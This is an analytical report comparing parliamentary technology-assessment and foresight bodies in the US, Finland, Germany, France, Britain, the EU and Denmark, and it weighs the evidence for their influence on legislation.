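The best evidence of harm from the closure is still the fall in scientific witnesses that Ban, Park and You found, but it does not show that Congress passed worse laws. Most of the other evidence is anecdotal. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, members sought out the office's old reports on weapons of mass destruction, according to a former staff member. In the same year, Senator Hatch decided to support embryonic stem cell research on the advice of a paediatrician he knew and a cancer researcher he regularly consulted. These stories suggest that members had to improvise, though they had always consulted people they trusted. The stories don't show that anyone would have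 voted differently with a report from the office.

A 2019 report from Harvard's Belfer Center attributes "ineffective or absent" legislation on science and technology to gaps in Congress's expertise. This may be true, but the office's closure was only one possible cause. The majority that closed it also cut committee staff and GAO, and the number of hearings fell by 63% between the Congress elected in 1978 and the one elected in 2014. Stronger evidence would be a particular law that went wrong because Congress lacked a fact the office would have supplied in time, though such a case would be hard to find because the office worked slowly.

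### Attempts to bring it back

Because the 1972 Act is still in force, supporters have mostly asked for money. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Push for the Office of Technology Assessment* reports that Rush Holt, a Democrat, wanted $2.5 million to restart the office in 2011, with its budget expected to grow later to about $35 million. The House rejected similar proposals by 236 to 191 in 2017 and by 217 to 195 in 2018. Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn't Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018) describes the second vote as largely along party lines. Once Democrats had a majority, the House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million, according to Behrens's *Congress Bolstering Its Access to S&T Expertise* (2019). The House passed the funding, but the final spending act left it out.

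Mark Takano, a California Democrat, also introduced a bill to modernise the office. It had 51 co-sponsors in 2019, only one of them a Republican. The number fell to 31 in the next Congress and 11 in the Congress of 2023 and 2024. Chatbots had already made AI a major political subject by then, so alarm about a new technology was not enough to create support. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats again asked for $6 million, but no Republicans signed the request.

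In 2026, AI became the main argument for rebuilding Congress's technical expertise, which Moran (2026) called for in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* and Tudor (2026) in *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology had published two draft bills in July that largely follow the 2019 review. Its *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would write GAO's team into law, require it to do horizon scanning and give it up to $13.4 million a year, subject to renewal after ten years. Its *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create the science adviser's office. Either chamber could dismiss the adviser by resolution, which would give the adviser a strong reason to avoid offending the majority in either one.

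On 29 October 2026 the Office of Rep. Mark Takano (2026) announced a new bill to revive the old body as the Congressional Office of Technology, this time with a Republican, Jay Obernolte, among the five sponsors. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks and could borrow scientists from universities and industry for up to a year. The bill doesn't specify a budget. Zach Graves, who co-wrote *Bring in the Nerds*, estimates that a modern equivalent would cost close to $100 million a year, compared with the $6 million that supporters have recently requested. Congress had about two months left to pass the bill when the sponsors introduced it.

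The two-week deadline would address the complaint about slowness, but slowness was probably not the main reason the office closed. The deadline could also strengthen the duplication argument, because the Congressional Research Service already provides quick answers. An employee there told The New Atlantis that anything taking two weeks "used to be called a 'major project'". The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* says the new office would also carry out long assessments, which are not the main job of either that service or GAO. That may answer the charge of duplication, but the old office also wrote long assessments for a few committees, and they did not win it enough defenders in 1995.

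## Finland's Committee for the Future

The Committee for the Future in Finland's parliament, the Eduskunta, consists of 17 sitting members who study long-term developments themselves and advise the government on them. By contrast, most members of the US Congress had never dealt directly with the Office of Technology Assessment, which is partly why it had few defenders in 1995. The Finnish committee has existed since 1993 and nobody in parliament is seriously trying to close it, but its effect on policy is much harder to establish.

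### Origin and design

The committee exists mainly because of two academics from the University of Technology in Helsinki, the Conservative Martti Tiuri and the Green Eero Paloheimo. Paloheimo entered parliament in 1987 because he thought politics was too short-sighted. According to Arter's *The Model for Parliaments in the Future?* (2000), he then spent five years canvassing almost every colleague in person. By 1992, 167 of the 200 members had signed his proposal to amend the constitution so that each new government would have to tell parliament its plans for the long-term future. Finland was then in its worst-ever recession, the Soviet Union had just collapsed, and the government had applied to join the European Union.

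Parliament's Constitutional Committee rejected the amendment. Among other things, it objected to making a government report on plans beyond its own term of office. As a compromise, Tiuri proposed leaving the constitution unchanged but telling the government to consider rules for a report at least once every electoral term. Parliament approved this by 96 votes to 54. The first report arrived in autumn 1993, and parliament set up a temporary committee to respond to it.

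Many members of parliament disliked the new body. Some thought the existing committees could look ahead themselves, and others objected to a committee that handled no laws or budgets. An experienced colleague warned one newcomer that it was "a bit of a hoo-ha committee". The Constitutional Committee voted 13 to 4 against making it permanent, and several party leaders also opposed it. But in a free vote in December 1999, the full parliament approved permanent status by 96 to 73, with Esko Aho, whose government had written the first report on the future, voting against. The change took effect in 2000.

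The committee does not draft laws or review the budget, though it can send opinions to the committees that do. Koskimaa and Raunio (2020), in *Encouraging a longer time horizon*, counted 82 opinions between 2000 and 2018, only one of which dealt with legislation. The committee works mostly on projects that its members choose. Since 1996 it has also been responsible for parliament's technology assessment, which many other countries give to an expert office. It has about four staff and a research budget of around €70,000 a year, so it often commissions its longer reports from outside experts. Its publications, listed on the Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future* page, include a 2025 study of humanoid robots.

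The committee's meetings resemble academic seminars, with little party discipline. Other MPs have ridiculed some of its experiments. In April 2021 it invited two characters created with GPT-3, an early large language model, to discuss the United Nations' development goals, as Koskimaa and Raunio recount in *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures* (2023).

### From government report to resolution

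The government submits its report on the future once in each four-year term. The prime minister and cabinet choose the theme, and the Prime Minister's Office coordinates the writing. Past themes include ageing in 2004, a carbon-neutral future in 2009 and the future of work in 2017 and 2018. The committee calls dozens of experts, clearly preferring academics to the interest groups that usually address Finnish committees. It then drafts a reply about as long as the government's report.

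Each resolution in the reply begins with the words "Parliament requires that the government". Once the full parliament approves the resolutions, the constitution obliges the government to report every year on what it has done in response. The annual report covers parliament's decisions in general, and the one for 2024, Valtioneuvosto's *Hallituksen vuosikertomus 2024 Liite 3* (2025), runs to 319 pages. The committee reads the part on its own resolutions and decides which to keep in force. This gives the committee a firmer claim to a response than the American office ever had.

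The main weakness of the cycle is that the committee usually finishes its reply at the very end of the term, when parliament is busy with other things. In the last completed cycle, the cabinet had discussed the draft report by December 2021. Officials then revised it after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and again after Finland applied to join NATO, and parliament received it only in January 2023. The committee called the delay regrettable. Parliament adopted the reply on 27 February, weeks before an election, so the government that had written the report had almost no time to carry out the resolutions.

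The current cycle is moving faster. Parliament was already examining the first part of the new report in November 2025, when the teachers' union OAJ (2025) submitted comments on it. In February 2026 Höijer (2026), a research director at the environment ministry, wrote in *Tulevaisuusselonteon I osa* that an update of its "drivers of change" was under way.

### Do the resolutions bind the government?

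Sources disagree on whether resolutions arising from the committee's work bind the government. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the global organisation of national parliaments, says in *Proactive parliaments* that they contain "binding requirements for the government". In the Rathenau Instituut's *Our foreign partners (6)*, Maria Höyssä, an adviser to the committee, calls them its most powerful weapon because the government has to follow up on them. But Koskimaa and Raunio (2020) conclude that resolutions "at best work as general guidelines", and that a government may legitimately neglect the committee's advice.

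Each year the committee reviews which resolutions to keep in force. According to Tulevaisuusvaliokunta's *Hallituksen vuosikertomus 2022* (2023), it heard 18 officials and outside experts in September 2023, then kept 24 resolutions and deleted one from 2019 because a newer resolution covered the same subject. The committee's next two reviews, *Hallituksen vuosikertomus 2023* (2024) and *Hallituksen vuosikertomus 2024* (2025), reprint the same 24 resolutions and leave all in force. Neither lists any hearings, assesses whether the government complied, or mentions a penalty.

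One of the 24 requirements is that the government raise research and development spending to 4% of GDP. Progress would be easy to measure, but the 2025 review does not report how close Finland is to the target. Other requirements are too broad for anyone to tell when they have been met. One is that the government strengthen social trust, tolerance, faith in the future and democracy by improving discussion of the government's report.

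If the government ignores a resolution, it stays on the list and officials have to account for it again the next year. This pressure is mild, but it can last for years. The IPU says that resolutions remain in effect throughout the government's term, but those of 2021 were still in force in October 2025, under a different government. A shrinking list doesn't prove that the government complied. Of ten resolutions adopted in March 2019, only two were left when the committee wrote *Valiokunnan lausunto TuVL 4/2022 vp* (2022), and it later deleted one of those as a duplicate.

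Some evidence suggests that ministries take parliament's resolutions seriously. Finland's national audit office, VTV (2014), found few shortcomings in how ministries carried them out, and most committees were satisfied. But the audit covered resolutions from the whole of parliament. Those of the Committee for the Future are harder to check because they tend to be general and to spread responsibility over several ministries. It is therefore misleading to call them "binding" in any sense beyond the duty to report.

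### A change in how the government looks ahead

The best evidence that the committee had direct influence comes from the government's report. The 2019 resolution that the committee later deleted had called on the government to base the report on the ministries' "joint and continuous foresight", and suggested that the ministries' shared findings could form its first part. The government's next report drew on the ministries in this way. Höyssä credits the committee, and says the report is more integrated than when the Prime Minister's Office wrote it alone.

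The timing and content of the resolution support her claim. However, the Prime Minister's Office had proposed "joint and continuous foresight" in 2014, five years before the resolution used the same phrase, and had spent much of the decade bringing the ministries' work together. The committee probably helped along a reform that officials already wanted.

Koskimaa and Raunio (2024), in *Political Institutions and Long-Term Policymaking*, think this kind of influence is the committee's main achievement. They interviewed 18 people from the committee, parliament's staff and the Prime Minister's Office, and identified three ways such a committee could affect policy. It can bring more people into the country's foresight work, including researchers, companies and opposition politicians. It can force the government to defend its view of the future in public. It can also consult citizens directly,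 as the committee did in 2013 when it collected ideas online for a law on off-road traffic.

These mechanisms are plausible, but the article states that their effect on policy was not measured. It describes the committee's direct effects as "selective at best". One interviewee compared Finland with Sweden, where the executive runs foresight and new governments have usually stopped their predecessors' projects. Finland's arrangements have lasted longer, and parliament's involvement is a likely reason.

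Better arrangements for foresight don't necessarily produce more far-sighted decisions, though. SGI's *Sensemaking*, an international assessment of governments, ranks Finland second for foresight and impact assessment. The same assessment describes the government's planning as rigid and finds it unclear whether the foresight unit in the Prime Minister's Office has changed how ministries work. To save money, the government also cut a research programme linked directly to the cabinet's plans.

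### What the members took with them

In January 2000 Arter sent a questionnaire to the committee's 17 members, and 12 replied. He also interviewed ten present or former members, as well as officials and members of parliament from outside the committee. About 73% of respondents thought the committee had been very or reasonably successful at bringing a long-term perspective into parliament's decisions, and nearly 82% thought the same about stimulating public debate. These percentages would fit eight and nine people out of eleven. The respondents were rating their own work, a few weeks after parliament had voted to make the committee permanent.

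The members' concessions are more informative. Half of them thought other members of parliament saw the committee as low in status, and none thought they saw it as high. Its deputy chair, Tarja Filatov, who had no obvious reason to understate its record, told Arter that "the committee itself has not done so much", but that its members had contributed significantly elsewhere.

Later research partly supports Filatov's remark, which describes indirect influence. For their 2020 study, Koskimaa and Raunio reviewed parliamentary documents and held 14 interviews, mostly with former chairs and senior parliamentary officials. The interviewees named committee reports on welfare reform, digital education and population whose ideas later appeared in government programmes. They also noted that four of the six prime ministers appointed since 2000 had served on the committee. One, Juha Sipilä, used his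 time as prime minister to start policies on themes he had worked on there. Another, Jyrki Katainen, said his years on the committee had significantly affected his political priorities.

Katainen was speaking at the committee's 25th anniversary celebration, where he was unlikely to say otherwise. It is also hard to separate what the committee taught its members from what they already believed. In 2000 Katainen, then 28, told Arter that he had actively wanted a seat because the committee's "intellectual, value-oriented work" appealed to him. The committee tends to attract politicians who are interested in broad questions, and some of them would have governed in much the same way without it. Comparing members with similar politicians who asked for a seat and did not get one would help, but no one seems to have done this.

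The committee's entry in the table published by EPTA lists its most important impact as "having and using visionary power" and doesn't mention any specific decision.

### Following artificial intelligence

AI is a fair subject in which to look for such a decision because the committee took it up early. For a report on AI, it asked 15 experts for a short article each, on subjects from healthcare to deepfakes and autonomous robots. Höyssä said the main purpose was to inform the committee's own members. Other parliamentarians also used the committee's knowledge. When the European Commission proposed laws on AI and other digital matters, the committee responsible for European affairs asked the Committee for the Future for an opinion.

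In February 2023 parliament adopted the committee's resolution on technology policy. It required the government to reform how ministries jointly manage that policy, so that Finland would use new technology to raise productivity, speed up the green transition and develop services that put people first, including supportive forms of AI. That September the committee heard evidence on the reform, including from a department head at the transport and communications ministry. In 2024 and 2025 the committee kept the resolution in force, in the same words, without identifying anything the government had changed because of it.

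The evidence of the committee's influence ends there. The government may well have reorganised its technology policy since then, but the resolution is so general that almost any reorganisation would match it. The EU's legislation on AI also gave ministries a much stronger reason to act than the committee could.

Earlier technology work ended in a similar way. In 1997 outside experts completed a study of plant gene technology in food production for the committee. The committee had invited members of the agriculture, environment and economy committees to help steer the study, which should have helped its findings influence legislation. The press received the report well, but Arter's history does not link it to any government decision. In June 1999 the committee asked Prime Minister Paavo Lipponen directly to devote the next report on the future to the problems of the information society, but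 the 2001 report dealt with population and work.

### Influence against survival

*Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures* argues that the committee's lack of direct influence helps to explain why it has lasted. A committee of this kind depends on the goodwill of parties and other committees, which have a reason to weaken or abolish it if it can delay or rewrite their bills. Otherwise, they can ignore it, enjoy the international prestige it brings and let interested colleagues take part. On this view, such a committee can't both have much influence on legislation and last a long time.

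The Finnish founders seem to have understood the danger, and they built the committee around a type of government report that cannot lead to a vote of confidence and did not intrude on any other committee's territory. In Germany, the Bundestag twice rejected a full committee on the future because established committees feared it could override them.

The same caution may explain why the committee's influence is so hard to trace. Its first reply to the government, in 1994, took no definite position on new nuclear power plants. If it had, later observers could have checked whether the government followed its advice. Broad resolutions are easier for parties to agree on and for a government to claim it has met.

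Koskimaa and Raunio emailed all 192 national parliaments in 2020 to see whether the pattern holds elsewhere. Only 16% replied, so they also checked every parliament's website. They found committees in Finland, Chile, Brazil, Austria, Iceland, the Philippines, Lithuania and Uruguay, and research centres attached to the parliaments of Estonia and South Korea. They interviewed ten officials and politicians about these bodies, and studied three that had closed.

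Israel contrasts most sharply with Finland. In 2001 its parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations, headed by a judge, Shlomo Shoham. The commissioner could attend committee meetings, recommend laws and delay bills that neglected future generations. These powers covered every subject except defence and foreign policy. Shoham used them actively, and senior members of parliament began to question them. When his five-year term ended in 2006, nobody appointed a successor, and the Knesset formally abolished the commission in 2010.

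Hungary's parliament created an ombudsman for future generations in 2008, with powers to investigate and potentially delay policies. Members disagreed about the economic effects of the ombudsman's actions. In 2012, two years after the Fidesz party's landslide victory, the post became a much weaker part of another office.

These cases fit the argument but don't prove it. Both of the powerful bodies were built around one person, while most of the survivors are committees, so it is hard to tell whether the powerful bodies ended because of their powers or their form. Israel's commission also lost its main patron, Joseph Lapid, who left politics in the year Shoham's term ended. More importantly, Shoham had strong powers but limited impact, and the executive rejected some of his recommendations. His commission is therefore stronger evidence that formal power endangers an advisory body than that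 influence does.

Argentina's experience counts against the simple version of the theory. Its Senate created a purely consultative commission in 2019, which threatened nobody, yet it disappeared within months when the government changed. Also, seven of the ten surviving bodies date from 2015 or later, and few have yet faced a parliament that wanted to save money or act on old grudges.

Chile's experience suggests that the trade-off is looser than the theory implies. Its Senate committee on the future, founded in 2012 and still in existence, helped to pass the 2018 law that created a science ministry. The IPU reports that the committee made sure the law included a council to propose long-term national strategies. Lithuania's committee can propose laws, and in May 2022 it adopted a resolution on energy independence with separate tasks for three ministries. The energy ministry responded with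 a plan to make public buildings more efficient by 2030. Russia's invasion of Ukraine three months earlier would probably have led to much of this anyway, but the committee had at least set tasks whose completion people could check.

Like the Finnish committee, the Office of Technology Assessment could not delay a bill, yet Congress still closed it. The difference may be that closing the office gave the new majority a visible spending cut. Closing the Finnish committee would save very little money, and it would take 17 seats away from politicians in several parties, most of whom had asked for them.

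## Technology assessment inside European parliaments: Germany, France, Britain and the EU

Most European parliaments that wanted technology assessment modelled it on the US Office of Technology Assessment. None built anything as large, and they divided the work between politicians and experts in different ways. Finland's parliament leaves the assessment to its own members. The German, French, British and EU offices were all set up between 1983 and 1990, and all four have outlasted the American one.

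| | Who chooses topics | Who writes | Recommendations | What happens to the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: TAB | The Bundestag's research committee, by consensus | An outside research institute, with commissioned experts | Usually options only | The committee approves it, then other committees and sometimes the full Bundestag discuss it |
| France: OPECST | Committees or the governing bureau of either chamber | Deputies and senators | Yes | OPECST's members decide whether to publish it, and can turn its proposals into amendments |
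| Britain: POST | A board on which politicians have a large say | Staff and visiting fellows | No | Members receive it as a short briefing, and committees use it in inquiries |
| European Parliament: STOA | A panel of members | Outside contractors | Options | The experts present it to interested committees |

The Bundestag contracts out the running of TAB. It invites bids every five years, and the same research institute in Karlsruhe has won each time since 1990. About every 18 months, the research committee asks all committees and party groups for topics. The choice of topics requires consensus because the government's parties have a majority on every committee and could otherwise suppress the opposition's requests, according to TAB's head in *Science Advice to Parliaments* (Grunwald, 2026). When the research committee approves a finished report, it certifies only that TAB has done the commissioned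 work.

The French parliament created OPECST because its members felt unable to judge the government's decisions on nuclear power, space and cable networks. It has 18 deputies and 18 senators, and one or two of them, called rapporteurs, write each report with help from a parliamentary official and outside specialists. In its description of itself in *Parliamentary Technology Assessment in Europe* (2012), OPECST says that rapporteurs may investigate any state agency and see its documents, except those on military matters or state security. OPECST can therefore demand information, which is one enforcement power, but it can't order an agency to change what it does.

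POST had to prove itself before Parliament would pay for it. According to EPTA, it spent its first three years as a charity funded by learned societies and scientific foundations. Both Houses took over its funding in 1992 and made POST permanent in 2000. STOA began in 1987 as an 18-month trial, and the European Parliament kept it on condition that it serve every standing committee.

*TA Practices in Europe* (Ganzevles and van Est, 2012) classifies parliamentary technology assessment offices by how far parliament, government, science and society each take part in running them. It was part of PACITA, an EU-funded project in which many of the offices described their own practice. It groups the German, British and EU offices as partnerships between parliament and science, and places the French office, OPECST, with Finland's in a group where parliament dominates. OPECST therefore differs most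 from the other three, and the two best-documented cases are OPECST and one of those three.

### The French law on radioactive waste

In the late 1980s France had no accepted plan for its most dangerous nuclear waste. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted to bury it deep underground and had chosen sites to investigate. Christian Bataille, a deputy and member of OPECST, told *Cigéo* (2013), a magazine published by the national waste agency, Andra, that the commission had chosen the sites on technical grounds alone and ignored local opinion. Opposition at the sites became so strong that the prime minister, Michel Rocard, stopped the work for a year and called for a more open process. The government then asked OPECST for help.

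OPECST had never studied nuclear waste. *OPECST et le nucléaire* (Parotte, 2019), based on official documents and about 30 interviews, reports that this inexperience was an asset because it looked like neutrality. Bataille reviewed every technical option, including those the engineers had set aside. He held public hearings at which scientists, industry managers, local politicians and opponents of the sites confronted one another.

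Bataille's report of December 1990 recommended that France stop looking for a burial site and build underground laboratories at several places, without assuming that burial was the answer. It also recommended research on long-term surface storage and on transmutation, which turns long-lived radioactive material into material that decays sooner. An independent committee of experts would evaluate all the research. He wanted an independent waste agency, a larger role for Parliament, and local committees to keep residents informed.

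According to Parotte, the law of 30 December 1991 contained all of the report's recommendations. The timing is consistent with the report having influenced the law, since the National Assembly debated the government's bill in June 1991, six months after the report (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu intégral*, 1991). But Rocard had called for more openness before Bataille started, so OPECST can't take credit for the general change of direction.

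But both texts contain the same distinctive combination of details: laboratories without a commitment to burial, parallel research on two alternatives, and a standing committee to judge the results. The law even gives OPECST a part in choosing the committee's experts (text published by Ineris, 1991).

Bataille's own testimony about his success is weak evidence, since he had every reason to be proud of it. It is more telling that the government appointed him in 1992 to negotiate the site of a laboratory with local politicians and residents, which it would probably not have done if it had thought his report unimportant.

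The crisis would probably have led to some new law anyway, but it is much less likely to have led to this one, because the official programme had considered only burial. The claim of direct influence therefore passes all four checks, including the one for rival causes, and no case in the American or Finnish record is as strong.

A large complication is that Bataille, who wrote the advice, was also the Assembly's rapporteur for the bill and guided it through committee. In December 1991 he and a senator, Henri Revol, signed *Rapport fait au nom de la commission mixte paritaire* (1991), the report of the joint committee that settled the remaining differences between the two chambers. Nobody can tell how much of his advice would have reached the law without his involvement in the bill.

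The law allowed 15 years for research. A few months before that period ended, Bataille and Birraux published another OPECST report, which concluded that deep burial was the only workable long-term solution, provided it was reversible. They also proposed a national plan for managing radioactive waste, an idea that Michèle Rivasi, a Green deputy, had introduced in a 2000 OPECST report. Parliament adopted almost all the proposals in 2006, including 109 amendments from Birraux and Revol. The EU did not require its members to draw up such plans until 2011.

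The exception was the money set aside for waste, which OPECST had wanted under public control but the law left with the companies that produced the waste. A representative of OPECST and a former director of the waste agency both told Parotte that this showed the limit of OPECST's power.

### The German blackout study

In 2008 four members of the Bundestag's internal affairs committee, each from a different party group, wanted to know what would happen in a long power cut across a large part of Germany. The *Grünbuch*, an earlier review of civil protection, had noted that no study of such a failure was available. The committee unanimously asked for one, and in June the research committee commissioned TAB to carry it out.

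Five TAB researchers, with €160,000 for outside expertise, studied the blackout's effects on telecommunications, transport, water, food, healthcare, banking and prisons, but not its possible causes. They also agreed with the members' spokesman to leave out nuclear power stations, because including them would have drawn the study into the argument over whether Germany should give up nuclear energy. In Grunwald's account, the results showed that many people would die within a few days.

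Private companies own about 80% of the infrastructure involved, and some refused to describe their emergency plans, citing commercial secrecy. TAB could not compel them to. The federal office for information security helped supply the missing information on telecommunications, but experts discussing the finished report still raised the lack of company data as one of the problems.

TAB completed the report in December 2010. It reached the press in the weeks after the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, before the committee had approved it. Some journalists used it to warn against closing nuclear plants quickly, and others to argue for local renewable energy. On 25 May the two committees held a public meeting about the report. Around 90 people registered, and the parliamentary television channel broadcast the meeting.

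Grunwald claims that the study led to a critical review of every affected area of civil protection and to measures that protect people and infrastructure better. Ganzevles and van Est claim less. They say the study raised awareness of how many bodies share responsibility for dealing with disasters and how badly those bodies need coordination, and that the interior ministry sent the report to a wide range of authorities.

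The study preceded these effects, but discussion of the subject had already begun. The *Grünbuch* had appeared, and the state of Baden-Württemberg had commissioned its own blackout study, led by experts from the Karlsruhe institute that runs TAB. The report's influence on the content of policy is harder to trace, since neither account identifies a new rule or budget line that matches a particular proposal in it. The testimony is also weak, because Grunwald runs the office and the PACITA account relies mainly on an interview with the project's manager. The ministry's decision to circulate the report is stronger evidence, because its officials had no need to advertise TAB's work.

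Fukushima alone could easily have prompted a review of disaster planning. Later measures could also have resulted from the pandemic and Russia's attack on Ukraine, which Grunwald himself says made the security of infrastructure much more important. The study probably had indirect influence, since it drew the authorities' attention to a problem they had hardly examined, but its direct influence on civil protection is unproven.

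TAB's study of nanotechnology is a better candidate for direct influence. In 2003, on the research committee's initiative, the Bundestag called on the government to fund research into whether nanomaterials harm health. Grunwald says the study led to this request. He also credits a TAB study of the twice-yearly clock change with the European Parliament's 2019 vote to end summer time. German Christian Democrats had passed the study to the Parliament. But the vote depended on the member states agreeing a common schedule, and it needed the support of members from many countries, most of whom had no connection with TAB. The claim about the clock change therefore needs much more evidence than the one about nanotechnology.

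### Keeping science and politics apart

Grunwald attributes TAB's longevity to a strict division of mandates. Politicians decide which questions matter, scientists investigate them independently, and politicians then decide what to do. If these roles mix, politicians may think they can order convenient results, and scientists may think they can make policy. He borrows a comparison with mapmakers, who can show several routes and what lies along each but leave the choice to the navigator.

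Several rules protect this division. TAB's head takes no instructions from the research institute that employs the staff, so the institute can't use the office to lobby for itself. Because all parties must accept the list of topics, none can easily dismiss a report as its opponents' project. People who use the reports seem to trust them. A representative of an environmental group told the PACITA researchers that citing TAB in a dispute was "uncomplicated", and a science journalist contrasted its neutrality with the self-interest of other sources. The Bundestag approved the current contract unanimously in 2023.

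TAB's survival is weaker evidence for the value of consensus than Grunwald suggests. He writes that consensus protected TAB from the party-political failures of the American Office of Technology Assessment, but that office also had a board split equally between the parties, and Congress still closed it. TAB also shares one of that office's weaknesses. After each election, 60% to 80% of Bundestag committee members are new, and most have never heard of TAB.

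The blackout study also shows that the division is less strict in practice. One member of the group that supervises TAB wanted the report to say more about renewable energy and to draw conclusions for an energy law that was being revised. Another member refused, and the group had to hold an extra meeting. TAB ended the dispute by offering to reword a few sensitive sentences. The substance apparently survived, but the need for consensus gave politicians some say over the text.

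The French experience supports the opposite arrangement, in which legislators write the reports. They can propose amendments, bargain with colleagues and return years later to ask what became of the advice, while scientists under contract can do little of this. A former president of OPECST told Parotte that he had mattered at least as much as the official rapporteur when Parliament discussed buildings in its energy transition law. He thought his colleagues listened because they knew OPECST did serious work.

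In gaining this access, OPECST lost its reputation for neutrality. It appointed Bataille rapporteur on nuclear waste ten times. In 1998 he and a co-author dismissed the idea of giving up nuclear power in the near future as wishful thinking. OPECST never gave Rivasi, the only Green rapporteur, another assignment on the subject. It also gave a larger role to members from the areas where the waste was to be buried, who had a direct interest in the project. People who had once seen OPECST as an outsider came to regard it as pro-nuclear.

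In 2016, after several failed attempts, OPECST's members secured a law that defined "reversible" burial, without first holding the usual hearings. They certainly influenced legislation, but it is doubtful whether this was still advice, because they already knew what they wanted and used their position to get it.

It is less clear that the loss of trust reduced OPECST's influence. In 2011 it complained that the waste agency and the nuclear companies were settling the costs of the burial project in private, and in 2014 it repeated the complaint because nobody had acted on it. But by then the project had moved from research to construction planning, so the companies, the agency and ministers made most of the decisions. Parotte links OPECST's decline to this change, which would probably have weakened even a neutral office.

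The evidence partly supports both arguments. Advice written by legislators went further into French law, and separation has helped TAB keep the trust of rival parties. But the two main cases are not a fair test of the designs, because the French government was in a crisis and needed a bill, while no pending German bill depended on the blackout study. OPECST's influence is also easier to see because it makes recommendations. A separate body can still have direct influence. For example, the Bundestag chose one of TAB's options for the Sänger spaceplane.

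### Does being close to parliament help?

In *Shaping the impact*, Cruz Castro and Sanz Menéndez (2003) compared eight European offices, using a questionnaire and interviews with the people in charge, and classified effects with the table from the TAMI project. They called offices "instrumental" if they mainly served parliament, as all four discussed here did, and "discursive" if they also had a mission to stimulate public debate, as in Denmark, the Netherlands and Switzerland.

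There was no sign that offices working mainly for parliament had more effect on legislation than other offices. The offices affected people's knowledge most and their actions least. The few examples of a strong effect on policy were Danish, and staff there admitted that they could not separate their own contribution from other causes.

One explanation is that access to parliament matters less in Europe than in the United States. European governments write most bills and rely on party discipline to pass them, so an office can have a committee's full attention and still have little influence on the decision. Committees in the US Congress have more power, so the American office's close ties to them were more useful.

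They also see a conflict between influence and survival, similar to the one researchers describe in Finland. An office gains trust by staying loyal to parliament and limiting what it does on its own initiative. If it campaigns for a policy, the current majority may welcome the help, but the next one may punish the office.

This evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers only eight offices, their directors had an interest in the answers, and the paper presents its conclusions as hypotheses. OPECST's success in 1991 is an exception to the general finding, but it fits the explanation quite well, because OPECST's advice became law when the government itself had asked for it and was looking for a way out of a difficult position.

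There is no comparable case for POST or STOA. In 2012 about 220 members of the House of Commons and 170 of the House of Lords had signed up for POST's briefings. One briefing, on rare earth metals, informed a Commons committee's inquiry into critical minerals. This shows that the committee used the briefing, but not that the briefing changed its conclusions. In 2014 STOA surveyed the 15 members of its own panel and a sample of parliamentary staff. Respondents considered STOA credible but wanted it to promote itself better among members outside the panel. The survey did not include those members, whose answers would have been more useful. In EPTA's comparison of the offices, STOA describes an objective way of measuring its effect on decisions as a future goal.

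Short briefings may still have effects that have not been proven. A member who understands a subject better may ask a sharper question or drop a bad amendment, and neither would leave a record that mentions POST. Tracing individual briefings into the questions that committees put to ministers would test this better than a readership survey, because an unusual fact or comparison from a briefing might still be recognisable there.

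## Public consultation as advice: Denmark and the Netherlands

The Danish Board of Technology gave parliament expert analysis, as the German and British offices did, but it also tried to influence its members through the public. The board asked ordinary citizens to study a technology and publish their judgement, so that politicians would hear from informed citizens as well as scientists and lobbyists.

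The Board dates from a 1985 act, which three opposition parties secured under a minority government. Ganzevles and van Est, whose Danish chapter comes mostly from the Board's own staff, report that these parties wanted different things. The Social Democrats wanted a research tool under parliament's direction, like the American Office of Technology Assessment. The Social Liberals cared more about public debate, in the Danish tradition of popular adult education. The act gave the Board both tasks.

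A committee of nine members of parliament oversaw the Board until 1995, when a new act abolished the committee and put the Board under the supervision of the research ministry. Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), a bill of the Danish parliament, reprints the 1995 act in full. The act directed the Board to favour methods that involve the public directly, let it choose its own topics, and barred members of parliament from its governing board. It did not require anyone to respond to the Board's advice.

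### How a consensus conference worked

The Board's best-known method was the consensus conference, which it adapted from the United States, where panels of experts had assessed medical technologies under that name since 1977. The Danes put lay citizens at the centre instead. According to Hendriks's *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (2005), they wanted to show policy makers the social context of a new technology and to stimulate informed public debate.

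According to the encyclopedia article *Consensus Conferences*, members of parliament could ask for a conference several months before they had to deal with an issue, so that the citizens' report would be ready in time. The Board also chose subjects itself. Each year it collected 50 to 200 suggestions and selected four to seven for projects of all kinds, based partly on whether somebody needed the answer and whether the timing was right.

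The Board then recruited a panel of citizens, chosen by lot according to Participedia, an online database of public participation. *The Danish Consensus Conference* (Perko, 2025) gives the usual panel size as 12 to 16 people. Such a panel is useful because it shows what people without a professional stake conclude after studying a subject, though it is too small to reliably represent the opinions of a whole country.

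The panel spent two weekends preparing, mainly by deciding what to ask the experts. This gave the citizens considerable control over the subject. Times Higher Education describes a British conference on plant biotechnology that copied the method. Its 16 lay members produced seven key questions over two intensive weekends.

The conference lasted three or four days and was open to the public. Experts answered the panel's questions and discussed them with its members. The citizens then wrote a final document with conclusions they could all support. Perko stresses that they were not supposed to reach these by majority vote or negotiation. Unanimity makes a document harder for politicians to dismiss, but it probably also makes the wording more general and so harder to trace in a later law.

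Finally, the Danish Board of Technology delivered the document to politicians and the press, and it could also ask to explain the results at committee meetings. The Board held more than 20 consensus conferences between 1987 and 2011. In 1993 a panel of 13 people discussed infertility in the parliament building. In September 1995 a conference in a Copenhagen theatre considered whether Denmark should allow gene therapy at all. The Board's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* contains the citizens' conclusions and the experts' papers, and presents the conference as a contribution to parliament's coming decisions.

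### Did the first conference change a research programme?

The first conference, in 1987, dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture. Some claim that it led parliament to exclude animal gene technology from a national research programme. Parliament did restrict such research, but its records give little support to the rest of the claim.

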